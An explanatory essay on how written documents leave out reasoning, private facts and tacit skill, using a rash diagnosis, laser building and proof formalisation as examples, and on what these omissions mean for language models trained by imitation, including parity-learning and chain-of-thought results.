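# How written text omits human reasoning, and what that does to models trained to imitate it

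## What an imitator of text sees, and what stays hidden

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text that people have written. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts it so that the words the author used get higher probabilities. The documents contain what their authors chose to write down, but much of what came before is missing, such as calculations on scrap paper, abandoned ideas, a phone call that settled the question, and years of practice. The model therefore learns to produce people's conclusions from less information than those people had.

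A patient sees a doctor about an itchy, scaly red patch on the forearm. The doctor records the symptoms and adds "not infectious, treat with a steroid cream". A later reader sees the symptoms and the conclusion, but little of how the doctor got from one to the other. The doctor had scraped some flakes off the patch and seen no fungus under a microscope, but never recorded the test. The doctor had also ruled out similar-looking rashes, using only symptoms that are in the record. And the doctor had seen thousands of rashes, and this one looked like eczema in a way the doctor would struggle to explain.

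The unrecorded scraping can determine which treatment is right. *When Steroids Backfire* (Skalka, Marroquin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43-year-old man whose doctor took a scaly rash on his neck and back for psoriasis and prescribed a steroid cream and another anti-inflammatory cream. The rash subsided, came back, and got worse over three months. A scraping then showed fungal threads. Steroids calm the inflammation and hide the ring shape typical of a fungal rash, while the infection continues. Two patients with similar records can therefore need opposite treatments, and a test that takes minutes tells them apart.

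### Language modelling as imitation

The terms *expert* and *imitator* come from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The expert is whoever produced the recorded behaviour, and the imitator is the model that learns to reproduce it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The word "expert" therefore does not imply skill, and a language model's experts include careless doctors and people who were guessing.

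*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses recorded situations, each paired with the action an expert took, to train an imitator to predict the action from the situation. In a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the steering wheel. The imitator is trained only to match the expert's recorded actions and gets no reward for arriving safely.

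*Next-token prediction*, the training task of language models, is a case of this. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as just a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, which creates a new situation by adding that token to the text. The usual training objective, which maximises the log-probability of the tokens in the data, is then exactly behavioural cloning.

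*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes two phases of training as behavioural cloning: pretraining, the long first phase on general text, and supervised fine-tuning, a shorter one on chosen examples. Developers commonly add a phase of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results and is not behavioural cloning.

### The hidden variable

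A *latent variable* is something that influenced the recorded data but does not appear in it. Write x for the recorded situation (the symptoms), y for the text that follows (the doctor's line), and z for whatever shaped the line without reaching the page. In the causal picture, one arrow runs from x to y and another from z to y. No arrow runs from y back to z, since writing "not infectious" does not clear a fungus off anyone's arm. The probability of a given line, given the symptoms, is then

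p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The last factor, p(y | x, z), is how likely the doctor is to produce each line y, given the symptoms x and the hidden material z. The factor p(z | x) is how often each possible z occurs among patients with these symptoms. Multiplying the two factors for every possible z and adding the products gives how often each line follows these symptoms in the archive.

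Training fits only the left-hand side of the equation. The imitator is trained on pairs of x and y, and nothing in the data separates the two factors on the right. Andreas describes text in general the same way, with the author's beliefs, desires and intentions in place of z. On this account, a language model's training data are samples of what people uttered, with their mental states already summed out.

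Suppose that of 100 patients with these symptoms, 70 have no fungus and 30 do, and that the doctor always takes a scraping and writes the steroid line exactly when the slide is clean. Then p(steroid line | x) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. An imitator that has learned this probability perfectly and samples from it also writes the line for about 70 patients in 100, in the same flat, certain wording. None of the doctor's 70 steroid patients has a fungal infection, but about 21 of the imitator's do, because its choice doesn't depend on the slide.

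*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a LessWrong post, explains that sampling from the sum over possible values of the unseen information is equivalent to guessing one value and then acting as confidently as if one had observed it. It warns that this can fail unnoticed, because nothing in the output marks the guess.

Suppose a lazy colleague never scrapes anything and writes the steroid line at random for 70 patients in 100. As long as the records stop at that line, the two doctors' notes have the same statistics, and no amount of training on them can tell the doctors apart. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) makes the more general point that a model can approximate human text well without having the same underlying process. Resnik adds that it would be shocking if models as good as current ones had captured nothing important of the human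 process. That seems right, but how well a model fits the text doesn't show how much of the process it has captured.

A latent variable can still leave traces in the text. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents from three types of simulated author, each with a different set of beliefs, without giving it the author's type. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the type with 98% accuracy. The network had come to represent an estimate of who was writing because a good estimate helps predict the rest of a document. In the formula's terms, more text in x had sharpened p(z | x). The same happens, more weakly, with the rash. Skalka and colleagues note that fungal skin infections are more common in people who play contact sports or have pets, so a record that mentions wrestling raises the odds of one, although it doesn't replace the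 slide.

### What more computation can repair, and what it cannot

The doctor's hidden material is of different kinds, and the difference decides what could ever make up for its absence.

Ruling out other rashes takes *recomputable steps*, which are hidden reasoning that someone could in principle work out again from the text. Psoriasis may come with silvery scale and pitted nails, and a family history of asthma or hay fever suggests eczema. If the record includes these details, a reader who knows some dermatology can redo the elimination. In that case, z is a function of x, so p(z | x) puts all its weight on one value and the sum reduces to a single term.

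The slide is *private information*, meaning the expert had it but nobody can derive it from the text. No amount of thinking will narrow p(z | x) to a single value.

The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, supports this. If t is any function of X, then t(X) cannot carry more information about another variable Y than X does: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Rearranging the symptoms can't produce the result of a test that the symptoms leave open. The theorem also seems to imply that working things out is pointless. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense, the message contains the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

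Their alternative measure asks how much X helps a predictor from a limited family V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in the family can reach. Giving the predictors X can lower H_V, and decrypting X first lowers it further, although decryption adds no Shannon information. Writing out the doctor's process of elimination can do the same for a model that cannot work through it in one step. Computation can therefore restore missing reasoning, but somebody has to supply a missing fact.

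The line between omitted steps that a reader can recompute and those that stay private depends on the reader's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and a simple learning procedure, with no human games, so computation alone can yield a great deal. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program with a short secret starting value. Without that value, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish its output from pure chance. A step that could in principle be recomputed may therefore be effectively private for a small model.

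A wrong answer alone also doesn't show whether the imitator lacked a fact or lacked the working. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes an expert who is quick at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator. An imitator that is worse at arithmetic copies this habit and so uses the calculator too seldom for its own abilities, even though it has every fact the expert had.

An imitator can't recover private information from more examples of the same sort. *RAIL* (2026) studies simulated tasks in which a teacher sees more than its student, so the teacher may take contradictory actions when the student's observations are identical. The mismatch remains even if the student practises and asks the same teacher more questions. Likewise, a thousand more notes from the doctor would add more pairs of identical symptoms with opposite treatments. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation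 for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove for a similar set-up that the student can at best match the teacher's average, and that no training removes the remaining loss. A record that includes the slide would help, as would an imitator that can order the test.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) draws this line differently. It treats web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and its "latent thoughts" include both missing reasoning and missing background knowledge. That is reasonable for general knowledge, such as what psoriasis looks like, because other documents in the training data can supply it. But no other document contains this patient's slide, so a model that fills in a result for it has made that result up.

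### The trained eye

The doctor's sense that the patch looked like eczema is *tacit knowledge*, skill or judgement that its owner uses but cannot fully put into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. His first example is riding a bicycle, which people can do well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. He put medical diagnosis in the same class: textbooks list the symptoms, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, cite findings that expertise in skin diagnosis depends more on "non-analytical pattern recognition" than on explicit reasoning. Longer notes from the doctor would therefore recover only part of this knowledge.

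Tacit knowledge can be either visible to an imitator or hidden from it, depending on whether the record includes what the skill was applied to. A doctor with a trained eye, for example, can look at a patch of skin and reach a diagnosis. If the record includes a photograph along with the diagnosis, an imitator with enough such pairs might learn the connection without anybody ever stating a rule. If the record describes the skin only as an "itchy, scaly red patch", most of what the doctor saw is missing, and for the imitator it is private information, like the slide.

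There is some evidence that a model can recover reasoning that experts leave out of their writing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations in which pupils made maths mistakes and novice and expert tutors replied, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novice tutors who received those steps came closer to expert scores than novices who received steps drawn from interviews with expert tutors. In this task, though, the text included both the pupil's mistake and the tutor's reply. The recovered skill was also fairly narrow, since it concerned how experts communicate their replies.

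### Predicting an expert and acting in the expert's place

Suppose the clinic also sends a sample from each patient to a laboratory, which tries to grow fungus from it and adds the result to the record some weeks later. A model reads the archive and predicts each line before seeing it. Given only the symptoms, it should predict a 70% chance that no fungus grew. After reading the doctor's words "not infectious", it should raise that to nearly 100%, because the doctor had seen the slide and the words are evidence of what was on it.

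When the model writes the line itself, the words are the same, but no one has scraped anything, and the chance of a clean culture is still 70%. If the model keeps predicting as it did in the archive, it will treat its own line as though the doctor had written it and continue with a clean culture. The presence or absence of the fungus is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables go together although neither causes the other. It determined both the doctor's verdict and the laboratory's result. A verdict that the model picks without access to the slide gives no information about the laboratory's result.

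In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model must therefore treat its own outputs as interventions, not as observations. Causal theory writes an intervention as do(a) to show that someone set the value from outside. They note that the distinction stops mattering if the model can see the hidden variable or infer it from its observations, because predicting the expert is then the same as acting in the expert's place. If the record included the slide, for example, the model could write what the doctor would have written.

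This problem is separate from the better-known one in which small errors pile up as a model continues its own text. Rohatgi and colleagues trace that problem to models that cannot represent the expert's distribution well enough. They show that if a model can represent it, then with enough data its output scores nearly as well as the expert's on any measure of quality that depends only on the prompt and the output. The correctness of a proof is such a measure, but whether this patient has a fungus depends on facts outside the prompt and the output, and an imitator that fits the archive perfectly will still get it wrong.

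## What people leave out when they write

The doctor who never recorded the skin scraping is invented, but real authors also leave out a great deal. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as how laboratories copy each other's equipment, how shoppers explain their choices, or how long a proof becomes when a computer has to check it.

### False starts

In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Medawar (1964) argued that the standard paper is a fraud because it misrepresents the thinking behind the work, not because scientists misreport their facts. Authors list their observations in the results section as if they had no idea what to expect, and wait until the discussion to ask what the observations mean. Medawar thought research runs in nearly the opposite order. A scientist starts with a guess, and the guess determines which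 experiments to run, which methods to drop and which observations count as relevant. He wanted authors to put the discussion first.

Medawar admitted to exaggerating somewhat and left it to later speakers to supply the facts. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins used interviews to record how physicists had designed a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. An early version used a row of pins as an electrode. The physicists tried fins instead, which didn't work too well. They suspected that the electric field had become too uniform, so they added trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but the wires worked in a different way than the physicists had expected. Collins also quotes a remark about having four theories of how such lasers work, all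 contradicting each other. A drawing of the finished laser would show the fins and the wires, but not the mistaken idea that led the physicists to add the wires.

### Skipped steps in proofs

In mathematics, we can measure how much a writer leaves out. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step and accepts no gaps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, whereas the proof assistant Lean requires all of them. Anyone who translates a published proof for such a program has to fill in what the author skipped. The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of the formal version divided by the length of the original. N. G. de Bruijn, who worked on an early system called Automath, thought the factor might be something like 10 or 20.

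In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compressed each text and its formal translation before comparing their sizes, so that long names and blank space would hardly count. A German book on the foundations of arithmetic came to 42 kilobytes and its Automath translation to 155, a factor of 3.7. His later list of cases, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, gives factors from 0.44 to 8.8, most of them near 4. Wiedijk suspected that people pick texts whose difficulty suits their software, so 4 may not be typical of mathematics as a whole.

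Research papers can leave out far more. Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Li and Paulson (2021), in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised results from three number theory papers. Counting lines, they estimated factors of about 25, 21 and 13, which they put down to arguments that the original authors had left implicit. One of the papers, by Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus, relies on the fact that, for any positive constant B,

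8B ln n + 1 < √n / 4 for all large n

The paper doesn't prove that square roots eventually outgrow logarithms, because this step is routine. The first formal proof took about 20 lines. A colleague's new tool for such limits later shortened it to one line, so the ratio of the formal proof's length to the paper's depends on the software as well as on the author. The paper also gives no proof of a claim about the spacing of prime numbers, which took 56 lines to prove formally.

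Skipped steps can also hide mistakes. Another of the papers claimed that an inequality held for every real number A greater than 1. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues found a counterexample while formalising the proof. The paper's authors corrected the claim to say that the inequality held for some such A, which was all the proof needed.

The de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal original, is a crude measure of what written proofs leave out. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) cites a range of 3 to 6 reported by Wiedijk and others, but gives 20 and upwards for one of its own proofs. It calls the factor "highly inexact" because mathematicians vary so much in how much detail they give.

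A more recent case has a factor below 1. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised a one-page proof, and the compressed formal version was slightly smaller than the original paper. They call this remarkable, since 4 is more typical and 10 is not unusual. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original paper also contains a literature review and a bibliography. But the formal version includes about 53 lines of argument that the original doesn't spell out. It is short mainly because the same researchers had already formalised the background theory and because an automatic search tool helped to find the justifications. The library and the tool supplied some of what a trained reader has to supply when reading an ordinary paper, so a low factor doesn't mean that the author left little out.

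AI systems now do this translation on a much larger scale. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how AI agents turned a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean within a week. Later in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long, and the Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each page of the original.

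But that ratio is not a de Bruijn factor, because Wiles could cite earlier results, many of which Claude had to prove. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, describes the work as formalising thousands of pages of literature. Anthropic puts the length at about 10.5 million lines without automatically generated boilerplate, and attributes roughly 7% of those lines to early attempts that failed. AI systems also write longer proofs than people do. *Lean Census* (2026) compared large Lean libraries and found median proof lengths of 22 to 49 tokens in those written by AI and 10 to 17 in those written by people.

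Even a perfect measure of this kind would miss false starts, because it counts only the steps of the finished argument. In 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in Wiles's proof. Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, and was close to giving up when he realised an approach he had discarded would work. A formal proof can contain every logical step of the repaired argument without recording the year of failed attempts.

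### What the laser builders could not get from paper

Collins was mainly interested in how the laser spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each for the names of the others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique by whether its laser worked.

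Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got it to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had the laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

Collins described one of the missing details many years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't give the wire's length, so people working from it naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their laser didn't work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

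Instructions could also be more precise than builders needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had done so with pieces of aluminium banister rail.

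Some of these omissions came from ordinary secrecy rather than tacit knowledge, since the physicists could have shared more and chose not to. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about.

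The builders often did not know which details mattered, so secrecy can't fully explain the omissions. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. A later article gave unusual detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not rule out that someone might one day build a working laser from published sources alone.

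The short wire also differs from Polanyi's example of the cyclist, who keeps their balance without being able to explain how. Once somebody noticed that the wire's length mattered, Collins could explain it in a few sentences. So although some tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words, some is tacit only because nobody has noticed it yet.

### When people are wrong about their own reasons

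Longer explanations would help less if authors are mistaken about why they reached their conclusions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

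Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that someone explaining a choice is usually inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker might, and that the explanation is right when this happens to be the real cause.

Others disputed the evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the 1977 article's review of earlier research selective and argues that its data could reflect participants' responses to what the experimenter seemed to want. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Limits of Introspection* traced another result, about whether people realised that a pill had affected how much electric shock they could bear, to unpublished data that the article described only briefly. The stockings are also an odd test, because people had to give a reason for their choice when there was no good reason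 to prefer any of the pairs.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving, argued that the accuracy of such reports depends on what people are asked and when. They reviewed experiments in which people solved problems while thinking aloud. People asked only to voice their thoughts as they come can report what they are attending to, and speaking may slow them down but does not otherwise change how they solve the problem. Asking them to explain each step can change how they solve it. Asking questions afterwards is riskier still, because people forget steps and make up others. The shoppers had to explain a choice they had already made, and they had probably never attended to what really influenced it.

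The two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Someone doing long division aloud can report the digit they are carrying, but they can't report an influence they never noticed. Most written explanations are less reliable than thinking aloud, because people usually write them after they have the answer.

### Text that does show its working

Plenty of written text is unpolished and contains more than conclusions. People post half-finished attempts on forums and argue things out in chats, tutorials work through tasks one step at a time, and software project histories record changes that programmers later reversed.

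How much reasoning people leave out depends on the task. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) accept that textbook solutions to simple problems, such as those in school algebra, follow the steps people take to solve them, but argue that solutions to hard problems do not. They support this more with argument and examples than with measurements of how much is missing from different kinds of text.

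Code history shows the same pattern on a small scale. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post, discusses a Google system that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made, not just their finished code. Edits show that a programmer wrote a bare skeleton first and added functions later. But they don't show the programmer thinking for five minutes, consulting notes or running the program to see what it did, so the record has gaps where the programmer had to stop and think. Forum threads are a partial exception, because people often post when they are stuck.

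Authors tend to skip a step in a proof when they expect readers to manage without it. Erdős and Straus left out the inequality about logarithms because their readers would find it easy. Authors also tend to leave out the search for an answer, however long it took, and this is the main reason the hardest thinking goes missing. A model trained on such text can therefore lack both the easy steps, which a specialist fills in without noticing, and the long searches, which even a specialist could not reconstruct from the finished page.

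### Which omissions a reader could make good

Most skipped steps in proofs can be recomputed, as the formalisers showed by working them out. Some papers also assume results because they are "known to the experts", and Xena expresses the hope that formalisation will expose these. Such results are harder to classify, because a strong enough mathematician could prove them again, if they are true, but for anyone else they are effectively private information.

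False starts in mathematics are also recomputable in principle, since anyone can try the same approach and see that it fails, but those in a laboratory are usually private. Without a reliable theory of the device, nobody could work out that fins would do badly in that laser, so somebody had to build it with fins to find out. A reader who never hears about the attempt has to build it again. The details that physicists deliberately held back are private as well.

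The laser builders' know-how was tacit, but some of it could be put into words. Once someone recognised that the wire had to be short, an author could write that down or keep it private.

The shoppers' preference for the right-hand stockings is tacit only in a loose sense, because the shoppers did not know they had it. As with the doctor's trained eye, a model could learn the preference from a record of where each pair lay and which one each shopper chose, but not from the shoppers' explanations alone.

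## Why missing steps make text hard to learn from even when no facts are missing

Erdős and Straus could leave out their inequality about logarithms because their readers already knew how to prove such things. A model in training has to discover the method from text that may show only the method's results. Learning can then be extremely slow, even if the text contains every fact the answer depends on.

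### The parity puzzle

A standard example in learning theory is *parity*. Someone secretly chooses 10 of the positions in a 20-bit string and keeps them fixed. Each training example is a random 20-bit string, labeled "odd" if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. The learner has to label new strings.

The examples can reveal the secret positions because the positions are the same in every example, whereas the doctor's slide was different for every patient. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 positions from 20. Any two choices give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so each random example has an even chance of ruling out any particular wrong choice. After 30 examples, the expected number of wrong choices that still fit is 184,755 / 2³⁰, or about 0.0002, so the examples almost certainly contain enough information to identify the positions.

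The hard part is finding the right ten positions. A learner that has found nine of them and ignores the tenth will be right half the time, no better than chance, because half the time the ignored bit is 1, which reverses the answer. The same is true of any smaller set of bits, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. It may have to try a large share of the 184,756 possible sets. With 50 positions out of 100, there would be about 10²⁹ sets.

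If each example also shows a running total, which gives "odd" or "even" after each chosen position, the learner can find the positions one at a time. The first total always matches the bit in the first position, so finding that position takes at most 20 checks. The second total differs from the first exactly when the bit in the second position is a one, so finding that position takes at most 20 more. All ten positions take no more than 200 checks. Anyone who knows the positions can compute the running total, so it adds no facts about the string, but it replaces one search through 184,756 sets of positions with ten searches through at most 20 positions each.

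### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent rather than by trying out sets of positions one by one. At each training step, this algorithm computes the *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the network's weights would affect its average error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. With parity, the gradient contains almost no information about which positions are right.

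Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, set out the argument, which builds on earlier work. The labels from two different secret sets are completely uncorrelated. If |H| is the number of possible sets and F measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, then

variance of the gradient across secret sets ≤ F² / |H|

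For 20 bits, changing the secret set typically changes the gradient by on the order of F/430. For 100 bits, the change is about F / (3 × 10¹⁴), and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so the network takes almost the same steps whichever set is correct.

From this, Wies and colleagues prove that if the number of training steps grows only polynomially with the number of bits, the network will almost certainly still be guessing at the end. The theorem relies on no unproved conjecture, but it covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all possible strings at each step. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, add that the theorem holds only if the small errors in the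 gradient follow certain worst-case patterns. They also prove a version for a finite set of examples.

Parity is also easy for a learner that uses algebra. Each example is a linear equation in 20 unknowns, one for each position, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the secret set, and the number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the number of bits. It succeeds because it combines individual examples, whereas gradient descent uses only their average. The parity puzzle is therefore hard for gradient-style learners, which include language models, but not for every kind of learner.

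### Training with and without the steps

Wies and colleagues also tested parity on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They used a standard 12-layer design and a secret set containing half of the positions. In one condition, the training sequences included intermediate results, starting with the parities of pairs of chosen bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the answer. The table shows how many training steps it took to reach 60% accuracy. Accuracy became almost perfect soon after that point.

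| Bits in the string | Answer only | Intermediate results shown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 185 | 79 |
| 16 | 211,660 | 333 |
| 32 | not learned after 2 million | 1,480 |
| 128 | not learned after 100,000 | 58,330 |
| 256 | not learned after 100,000 | 720,160 |

Without intermediate results, every two extra bits multiplied the training time by between about 4.5 and 8, reaching some 1.5 million steps at 18 bits. Training time grew faster than the number of possible sets, which grows less than fourfold with every two bits. Showing the intermediate results made the task learnable with many more bits, though it still took substantial training, as the 256-bit case shows.

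A model trained only on answers might fail because it has no room to compute the intermediate results, or because it has the room but doesn't learn what to compute. Kim and Suzuki's experiments with 64-bit strings help separate these two causes. Their answer-only model could run repeatedly on its own output, so it had room for a full chain of intermediate results, but training compared only its final answer with the correct one. The model stopped improving almost at once and stayed at chance.

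A second model received the correct earlier results whenever it predicted the next one, and it solved the puzzle. A third was trained on the same intermediate results but had to build on its own earlier predictions. It got better at the intermediate results but never at the final answer, because one unsolved parity early in the chain keeps the model from getting the results that depend on it. It could learn the puzzle once Kim and Suzuki added a filter that held back later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

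Ordinary next-token training resembles the second model's training, because a language model predicts each word of a document from the words the author wrote before it. If the author included the steps, the model gets the correct steps as it learns.

Kim and Suzuki also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update when it receives the correct steps. They fixed much of the design in advance, including a function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only had to learn which positions to combine. The standard transformers in the other study had no such help, which makes their results the better guide to practice. Wies and colleagues also cite a result for a more familiar task, adding eight-digit numbers. A model trained with intermediate calculations exceeded 99% accuracy, while one trained without them reached about 35%.

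### What hidden steps cost in examples and computing time

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond parity to a general setting, in which an unknown rule reads a string and produces the next token. The rule is applied T times, with each new token added to the string, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees only prompts and answers, while another also sees the tokens in between. Both have to predict the answer to a new prompt.

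The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the set of possible rules is. A common measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the steps are visible, m training examples of T steps each contain mT places where the learner can see what the rule did next. By a standard counting result, the rules can produce at most (emT/d)^d patterns of behaviour at those places, where e is about 2.718. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this bound, which gives roughly d log T.

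If the steps are hidden, the learner has to allow for every string the rule might have produced along the way, up to 2^T of them for each prompt. Replacing T with 2^T in the count turns log T into T, so the number of examples needed becomes roughly d × T. Joshi and colleagues show that for some sets of rules no learner can avoid this growth. A thousand-step chain of reasoning can then take about a thousand times as many examples as a single step.

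Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later sharpened both results in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They compare the two situations to learning mathematics from a master's polished proofs and learning it by also watching the false starts. They prove that when the steps are visible, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. When the steps are hidden, that number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between. Hiding the steps therefore greatly increases the number of examples needed for some tasks and doesn't increase it for others. They also prove that no single measure of the usual kind can be used to predict which tasks avoid linear growth.

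Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, found a simple method that needs the fewest examples possible when the tokens are binary and the steps visible. It trains several models on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each token. To get the whole chain right with error rate ε and a probability δ of failure, it needs on the order of

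(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, which is also what it takes to learn to predict a single token. With every step on show, a long argument requires no more examples than a short one.

Often, though, a learner has enough examples, and hidden steps matter more because they increase the computing time needed to learn from them. Joshi and colleagues show that when there are finitely many possible rules, the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, whether or not the steps are visible. This is why about 30 examples are enough for the parity puzzle.

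Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with rules that add up weighted bits and output a one if the sum passes a threshold. If the steps are visible, a learner can find suitable weights in polynomial time by linear programming. If the steps are hidden, then under a standard assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed advantage over guessing, so there is no efficient alternative like Gaussian elimination for the parity puzzle.

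The result assumes that threshold circuits of some fixed depth, which are small networks of yes-or-no units, are hard to learn. This assumption holds if any one of three problems is hard: breaking RSA encryption, a related problem called Decisional Diffie-Hellman, or a certain problem about finding short vectors in lattices. An attack on one of them would therefore not overturn the result.

None of them is a theorem, however. The assumption implies that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still treated this as unproved on 24 November. In a broader result of the same kind, Wies and colleagues show that a simple network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if the training data include every step of the computation. Under similar assumptions, some of these functions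 cannot be learned from answers alone by any efficient algorithm.

These theories compare learners that see all the steps with learners that see none, but most human text shows some of them. In the parity experiments, the number of intermediate results grew in proportion to the string's length, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number would help as much. A proof that omits only what its readers find easy may therefore be much better training material than the theory of hidden steps suggests.

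### What a model can compute before it writes anything

Missing steps cause another problem if a model copies the omissions in its own answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before producing a token. When it writes a step down, it can read that step back and continue from there, so a model that skips steps has to fit more of the work within that limit.

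Xiang and colleagues give an example from early 2025. They asked language models to evaluate

(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x

at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and Claude never got it right when they answered immediately. Models do much better on such questions when asked to work step by step. They can then factorise, cancel and subtract in separate lines, and each line is easy given the last.

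Kim and Suzuki cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, and by Li and colleagues, which shows that transformers can solve wider classes of problems if they write out intermediate steps, and that the gain depends on the number of steps. They also cite a result by Feng and colleagues that a transformer of constant size can solve basic arithmetic tasks step by step but cannot solve them directly.

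The claim that written steps help has firmer support than the claim that some problems are impossible without them. A theorist can show that steps help by describing a transformer that solves the problem with them. Proofs of impossibility usually compare a transformer with TC⁰, the class of threshold circuits with fixed depth and polynomial size, and then assume that some problem of interest lies outside that class. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls it a central open problem to prove that some explicitly given function needs more than polynomial size in fixed-depth threshold circuits. Strong results are lacking even for depth three.

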